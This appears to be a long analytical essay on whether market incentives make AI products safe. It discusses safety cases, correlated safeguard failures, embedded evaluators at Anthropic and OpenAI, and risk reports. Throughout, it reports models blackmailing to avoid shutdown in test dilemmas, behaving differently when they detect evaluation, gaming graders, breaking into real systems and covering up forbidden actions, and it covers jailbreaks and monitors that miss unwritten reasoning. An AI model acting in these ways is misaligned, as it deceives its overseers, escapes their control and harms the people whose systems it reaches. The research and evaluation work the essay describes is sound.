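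Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems at the AI Now Institute, thinks that AI companies have skipped the step in which society decides how much risk it will accept from a particular use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes this as the first step in traditional safety engineering. Engineers then turn the decision into a threshold and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold in a defined setting. Thresholds can be numerical. On one common four-level scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail at most one in 10 times it is needed, and one at the highest level at most one in 10,000.

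AI companies also use the term "safety case" in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond to them. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies have changed the term's meaning. A claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" gives no probability and does not define a catastrophe. They write that this puts decisions about acceptable risk, including the number of deaths, "in the hands of AI technologists themselves." They write mainly about military AI, where strict numbers are easiest to justify, but a medical assistant plausibly needs a threshold for deaths too, even if a homework assistant hardly does. ISO/IEC's definition of tolerable risk refers to the values of society, which a provider has no special authority to determine.

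### Whether tests cover real use

A kettle boils water in a kitchen much as it does in a laboratory. Language models are used in a far wider range of situations, since users can type anything and agents encounter websites and files that no tester has seen. Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car could be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless in cold rain. He is willing to believe that developers can make a language model extremely reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but he points out that models sometimes "go off the rails" in strange situations.

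Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. They used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's internal activity registered that it was being evaluated but its written output never mentioned it. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will overstate how safe it is. Volkswagen's diesel cars had the same defect, but in that case engineers had deliberately programmed the software to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

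More realistic tests would help, and AI can generate large numbers of them. But Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, report that current automated auditors, which are models that test other models for bad behavior, often produce unrealistic investigations. In their first attempts to train a better auditor, it learned to manufacture alarming findings that earned a high score. Comparing pairs of investigations and including some harmless models among the targets both worked better.

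### How far safety training carries over

No provider can train a model on every situation it will meet, so safety training has to generalize to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how well it did so in some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers attributed Claude 4's behavior mainly to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas had the model acting as an agent with access to email and other tools.

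Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training, then tested it in three kinds of scenario designed to give it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | How often the model took the harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining very similar traps | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
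| More examples with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of almost exactly the right behavior made only a modest difference, while explaining the reasons made a large one. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only helps the user think it through. This training looked quite unlike the test, but it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about traps, and it produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the examples mattered a lot. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate went back up to 19%.

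In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories related to blackmail. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary chat exercises helped somewhat.

Training closely on the test lowered the rate of bad behavior on it but didn't improve the results of separate audits, so the test score alone was misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released, went through such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

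These results give premise 2 some support. Kutasov and colleagues found a plausible cause, tested it, and developed a remedy that needed few resources and also worked in cases they hadn't trained on. But they studied their own company's models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and don't fully understand why the remedy works. They also say that their tests can't rule out other situations in which Claude would do harm.

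*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, people had already noticed all ten failures and built benchmarks for them.

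Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training can generalize surprisingly well even though developers can't yet rely on this.

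### Whether safeguards fail independently

Engineers and AI providers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Suppose a provider uses safety training, an input filter and an output filter, and each misses 1 dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, a dangerous request gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures are what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats all three safeguards at once. One example would be a kind of request that was absent from the training of all three. The shared cause alone lets through a tenth of 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent and add 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, less than 1 in a million. The total is therefore almost exactly 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times the rate in the first calculation.

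On the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, 1 in a million would be a hundred times better than the strictest level requires, while 1 in 1,000 falls on the boundary between the second and third of the four levels. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference, because the shared cause would defeat it too. If the shared cause accounted for a hundredth of failures instead of a tenth, the total would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

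A metal kettle has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a live wire touches the kettle's body, the earth wire carries away a large current, which melts the fuse. If the earth wire is broken, the fuse may not melt, so one fault can disable both safeguards. A ground-fault interrupter, like the one in a hair dryer's plug, is a good backup because it works differently and needs no earth wire.

It is hard to say how different a language model's safeguards are from one another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven techniques for keeping AI systems from doing harm against seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how far their failures overlap. Dung and Mai point out that if every technique failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. The tenth in the calculation above is an illustrative assumption, and the true fraction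 for any commercial model could be much smaller or larger. But there are reasons to expect it to be substantial. Safety training and filters may rely on similar examples of dangerous requests, and a provider may build its filters from its own models.

Several monitors of a language model could also fail together for the same reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several kinds of monitoring depend on reading it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, every monitor that relies on it gets worse at the same time. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that look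 at a model's internal activity instead. These may also miss things, but probably different ones, so they are useful for the same reason as the interrupter.

### Whether someone is trying to break the product

ISO/IEC asks designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that follows from readily predictable human behavior. Drying one's hair in the bath fits that description, and so, arguably, does asking a chatbot for help with a crime. But the criminal will try again if the first attempt fails, whereas appliance designers rarely have to plan for someone who spends weeks looking for a way to make a product dangerous.

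Even a low failure rate can let an attacker through, because the attacker can keep trying. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With a 1-in-a-million chance per attempt, it would be about 0.1%. Attackers also learn from their failures and tell each other what worked, so later attempts may succeed more often. But the provider can notice a suspicious series of requests, close the account, and fix a weakness for everyone once it knows about it.

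Byrnes writes that, despite years of work, nobody has yet made a language model immune to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Khlaaf and Myers West call the safeguards that come out of red teaming "insufficient and brittle", and complain that AI companies have changed the meaning of this term as well. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond, but in AI the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, often without a particular use in mind. Anthropic's bounties fit the older meaning somewhat better, since they tested specific filters against a specific danger. The company set a goal of automating the work partly because it might one day need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its bounty program could simulate, including state-backed teams.

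Safety engineering is possible even against an attacker. UL rates safes by how many minutes they resist experts with tools, and a bank can pair a 30-minute safe with an alarm that brings the police within ten minutes. A similar rating for a model might give the hours of skilled effort needed to get past its safeguards. But it would go out of date quickly, because an attack on a model can spread as text and takes almost no effort to repeat.

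### Refinement, systems and getting it right the first time

Yann LeCun's point about jets, that machines become safe through continual refinement, is an answer to much of this. On this view, the gaps in current safeguards are normal for a young technology. *Teaching Claude Why* describes an example of such refinement, from failure to diagnosis to fix.

Refinement depends on good diagnosis, however, and aviation sets a high standard. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online essay very critical of AI companies, quotes an investigation into a jet engine accident. Investigators traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one fan blade, number 13, which had gone through 32,636 flight cycles. They also found that 15 other cracked blades had averaged about 33,000, a pattern that airlines can use to schedule inspections. Nobody can yet trace a language model's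 failures this precisely. Engels and Nanda could not find a comparably specific cause, even though they could see the training data. The essay is right that engineers understand jet engines better than language models, but its claim that AI companies are not "even mildly cautious or rigorous" is unfair to the work by Kutasov and Lindsey.

Byrnes objects to relying on refinement for a different reason. Refinement works as long as developers can run low-stakes tests of the exact thing they care about. But he expects AI will eventually be able to take power from people irreversibly, and no safe test can reproduce that situation. Improving AI gradually would not remove the problem. If you fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he writes, it doesn't help to start with a bomb a tenth the size and work up. He concludes that developers need the deep understanding that let his former colleagues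 build an instrument that worked on its first trip to the sun, but admits he doesn't know how they could get it. LeCun does not expect AI to escape human control in this way, so they disagree less about engineering than about what AI will become. Byrnes doubts that the dangerous kind of AI will be a language model, which limits how far his argument applies to products now on sale.

Another reply to the pessimists is that they should assess the whole system rather than the model. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover compares a model to a hard disk and writes that it makes no sense to ask whether a disk is safe. It would be reckless to keep a hospital's only copy of its patient records on one disk, but the same disk can be part of a very safe system that stores copies in several cities, so that one hurricane can't destroy them all. He would call a program safe if it could only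 output "hot dog" or "not hot dog", however clever the model inside it. He would not say the same of a program that used that model to give diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor.

Khlaaf agrees with much of this. She and Myers West write that "there are no standard assurance or assessment approaches for 'general' safety", just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Snover concludes that engineers should stop waiting for a safe model and build safe systems around the ones they have, while Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that many AI systems would fail the established tests for critical uses. They also call the focus on existential risk speculative and say it distracts developers from ordinary hazards, so they would reject much of Byrnes's reasoning even though they share his low opinion of current practice.

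The system view works well for the pharmacy. Its engineers could limit the assistant to looking up drug combinations in a database that pharmacists have checked and passing every other question to a person. That would be the kind of safe design ISO/IEC puts first, and it would not require a better model. But the pharmacy would lose much of what makes a language model worth buying, its ability to answer questions nobody planned for.

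The system view has two other weaknesses. Snover's first step is to know how a component fails, but he concedes that models, unlike disks, don't come with a sheet of failure rates. An engineer at the pharmacy would have to guess at numbers that only the provider can measure. The view also assumes that whoever builds the surrounding system wants it to be safe. A criminal user chooses that system himself, so his potential victims depend on the provider's safeguards on the model for protection.

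The confidence needed also varies greatly between uses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) were among the first engineers to propose structured safety cases. Their paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argues that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods do not scale up to provide it. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 cases, a tester needs about 300,000 trials in a row without a failure. A provider can run that many tests on a language model far more cheaply than a manufacturer can boil 300,000 kettles. But the result holds only if the test cases resemble real ones, including requests from people trying to get past the safeguard, and only until the provider changes the model.

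## What AI companies already do about safety

The largest AI developers spend money to study how their models misbehave, test them before release, publish safety frameworks and let outsiders inspect part of their work. Supporters of the market argument can fairly cite this as evidence for premise 1, that an unsafe product costs its maker money, because no law required most of this work when it began. But the effort varies widely between companies, and outsiders who looked closely at some of the best work were only partly reassured.

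### Research, staff and computing power

AI companies publish a good deal of research that makes their own products look bad. Anthropic, for example, has published work on blackmail by its Claude models. OpenAI has worked with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, or secretly working against their developers' intentions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists some results of this work. One study stress-tested the training that OpenAI uses to prevent scheming, and another showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behavior. A third found that during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, models can increasingly favor satisfying their grader over doing what the user or OpenAI's leadership wants.

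Safety work also takes computing power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search, in the summer of 2026, for cases in which Claude had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did, and found three incidents. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

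No appliance maker could check its product's past behavior on this scale. But Anthropic's first scan missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Staff noticed the gap in August because they were gathering transcripts to share with an outside evaluator, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). This is better evidence of commitment than a research paper, because a delay in training can lose a company its lead over rivals. However, the slowdown came after the models had broken into other people's systems.

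Companies' safety budgets and staff numbers are hard to compare because much of the work also serves a commercial purpose. Training that stops a model from making up medical advice also makes it easier to sell, so one company might count it as safety spending and another as product development. Promised resources are also an unreliable guide to actual investment. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

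### Testing before release

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. For GPT-5, outside groups examined how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a more recent case, in which Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions. OpenAI reported the results in the model's July 2026 system card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a new model.

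Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before its release, and a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could do damage in that time, such as tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on things that a test of the model does not cover, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs. UL inspected factories for a similar reason.

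Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used this access to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. It reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

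### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Anthropic published the first major safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have their own. A framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but the company can change it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

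Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models then in use was "very low, but not fully negligible." A review by METR was published alongside it. The company's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

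These reports are more like an engineer's safety case than most of what AI companies publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims and gives the evidence for each, so a critic can say which step fails. It also has a section on how the argument could be wrong. But it describes the risk as "low" without giving a number, so Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to AI safety cases applies here too.

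### Nine developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence from public documents and a voluntary company survey. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, grade each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, such as whistleblower policies and external testing. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the grades on the American scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0. The experts judge companies against a fixed standard, so even the best company can get a mediocre grade.

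In the summer 2026 edition, it did:

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
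| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Leaving out the grades for "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a similar catastrophe, hardly changes the ranking. A simple average of the other five grades raises Anthropic to about 2.8, a B-, and only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were almost level, change places. This matters because someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that such a catastrophe is unlikely might object to grading companies on it, particularly as the panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, two computer scientists who have long warned of such dangers.

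A more serious limitation is that the panel grades what companies do and disclose, which may differ from how safe their products are. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that did careful work in secret would get a poor grade. A newer comparison looks instead at how leading models behave as agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst.

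The gap between the top and bottom of the table is wide. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models scheme or can do AI research unaided, and OpenAI with strong external testing. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking the results of dangerous-ability tests to release decisions. Nearly all hair dryer makers met the same standard, but whatever pressure the market puts on AI developers has not brought them to a common level.

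The table doesn't show that regulation works better. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has the most extensive AI law of any of these places. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, two months before the European Commission could begin to enforce that law against the makers of general-purpose models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished above xAI, although none of the three Chinese developers has published a safety framework. The institute writes that the Chinese developers' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own initiative.

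### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like its own employees have. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

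Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the reason for the arrangement. The company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read the confidential material and then tell the public their conclusions and reasons. The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they should not own its shares or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

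METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, because a report that sped up the race could itself do harm. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

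Sam Altman made a similar promise in September 2026, after details of the attack on Hugging Face became public. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
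| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation are | Six weeks; publishes nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

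Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the restrictions on its work. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, but it can say publicly what it asked for and didn't get. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

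The ban on publishing results about internal models is particularly restrictive. Transluce will study at least one such model, but if it turned out to be deceptive, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. Internal models also most need outside scrutiny, if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI restrict how it can use conversations with employees, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

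Critics told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

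Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but is glad that it voluntarily chose credible evaluators. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose role looks to him much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Evaluators need reliable methods as well as access. UL could test products against a written standard, but Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people who talk about "auditing" assume a science that does not yet exist. Even with full access, an evaluator would have to rely largely on judgment.

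### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim, in its August 2026 report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 15, 2026. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report, and it wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support that rating.

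METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which contained material that the public version left out, and they describe their review as fairly lightweight. They started before METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, so they didn't have the access that came with working there. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

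Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to be capable of doing much harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that the known forms of misalignment would probably cause little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior is very unlikely, given how it trained and tested its models. Finally, it argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most attempts to cause a catastrophe. Like a kettle's safety, this case relies on both safe design and guards, but its first step depends on what the models cannot yet do.

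METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the first layer, the models' limited abilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

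The reason for the low risk matters because some reasons last longer than others. If a kettle is safe because its body doesn't conduct electricity, next year's kettle with the same body will be safe too. But when the argument for a model's safety is that it isn't yet good enough at covert sabotage, each more capable model weakens that argument, even if the company's safety work is as good as before. Anthropic accepts part of this in its report, which lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

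METR also reviewed the section on automated R&D in two editions of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August edition and draws on much more internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

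Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders publish such criticism, because a company that does so is taking safety more seriously than one that doesn't. Still, although Anthropic has the best grade in the industry, it could not convince a sympathetic reviewer that the risk was low more because of its safety measures than because of its models' limits.

### How much of it is voluntary

Much of this work began before any law required it, but three laws now cover parts of it. The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and they require developers to test the most capable models and take measures to reduce serious risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE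 Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, adds similar duties from January 2027.

| Practice | Early example | When a law began to require it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | August 2025 (EU) |
| Published report on a new model | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | January 2026 (California) |
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | January 2026 (California) |
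| Evaluators with employee-like access | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | No law yet |

The first three practices started about two to three years before the law required them, so legal duties can't explain why the leading companies adopted them, though they may explain some of what happened later. The Future of Life Institute observes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies also knew for years that such laws were likely, and a firm that expects regulation has reason to show that it can manage without it, or to shape the rules by setting an example. Nobody can say how much of the early work came from expecting regulation and how much from buyers, employees or the founders' own convictions.

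The laws also leave companies a lot of freedom. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they write, but lets them decide how much risk those frameworks allow. The Future of Life Institute found that the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. For instance, it could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

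Outside evaluation is the least settled safety practice. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for outside evaluation, with some exceptions. In the United States, the signers of September's White House Accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling that pledge. Two months earlier, it had set out principles for how it wanted such assessments to work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

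Government pressure has grown since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Three bills in Congress, none of which has passed, would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. An AI company's use of an outside evaluator in January 2027 will therefore be weaker evidence of what companies do voluntarily than the use of one in March 2023.

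### Whether the investment is enough

This work shows that the weak form of the market argument is right: some AI companies will work on safety without regulation. Leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test their models, study their failures and invite criticism, and they did much of this when no rule required it. Without regulation, some of their competitors would come closer to doing nothing about safety.

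The strong form concerns the precautions that companies don't take. Suppose a developer could reduce the risk from its model in ten worthwhile ways and pays for six of them. An outsider would see six real and expensive safety programs, but whether the model is safe enough could depend on the other four. Readers can't tell from the number of transcripts that Anthropic scanned or evaluators that OpenAI admitted, because neither number shows how much effort would have been enough.

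A safety standard gives at least a rough idea of how safe an appliance must be, and a laboratory can check whether the appliance meets it. Cotra argues that the methods for checking AI for misalignment do not yet exist. A developer could sincerely want to spend enough on safety and still not know whether it had.

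## Whether buyers reward safer products

A developer that knew exactly how safe its model was would still need a reason to pay for making it safer. In the market argument, that reason comes mainly from buyers. Market discipline works in four steps:

1. A product harms someone.
2. Buyers learn of the harm.
3. They trace it to the product.
4. They switch to a rival, or pay less.

If buyers fail at any step, the maker loses no sales. When a hair dryer kills someone in the bath, the family has no trouble with steps 2 and 3. But a customer who falls ill after bad advice from the pharmacy's assistant may blame the infection she was treating. If she does complain, the pharmacy has to work out whether the provider's model or its own list of medicines was at fault.

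### Sales after a scare

The economists Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, collected cases in which buyers got through all the steps:

| Product | What buyers heard | What happened to sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol painkillers, 1982 | Seven people died after taking contaminated capsules | Market share fell from 35% to 5% |
| Odwalla juice, 1996 | Bacteria in the juice killed one person and made sixty ill | Sales fell by 90% |
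| Audi cars, mid-1980s | Cars accelerated suddenly by themselves | US sales fell from 74,000 in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988 |
| Suzuki Samurai, 1988 | *Consumer Reports* called the car unsafe | Sales fell by 63% |

Losses this large give any company that remembers them a strong reason to avoid a scandal. But buyers acted on beliefs that were sometimes wrong. A US government study later attributed the sudden acceleration in Audis to driver error, so the cars may have had no defect. In Tylenol's case, a poisoner had tampered with the capsules. The maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons for free Tylenol, and by the end of the year Tylenol's market share was back up to 24%.

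Buyers sometimes reward safety. Volvo has charged one of the highest premiums of any car maker, apparently because its cars did well in crash tests and had safety features that rivals lacked. Cirrus became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes partly by fitting a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Bottled water sells for hundreds of times the price of tap water, and many people buy it because they think it is purer, whether or not it is.

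Polinsky and Shavell picked these examples to show that market forces can be strong, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. They expect a weaker response when losses are small or rare, hard to trace to the product, delayed by many years, or concealed. They also expect buyers to know more about widely sold products, because journalists and regulators look for problems that affect many people. A specialized model used in a few hundred clinics probably doesn't get the attention that ChatGPT does.

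### Quality that buyers cannot see

Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 of expected injuries. Buyers who understand this will pay $25 more for the saw, so the maker will add the guard without any rule or lawsuit. Buyers who don't know about the injuries will choose the cheaper saw. Since real buyers are never perfectly informed, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that market incentives alone will generally produce too little safety.

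The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they will keep them. Buyers then realize that only bad cars are left and offer $4,000.

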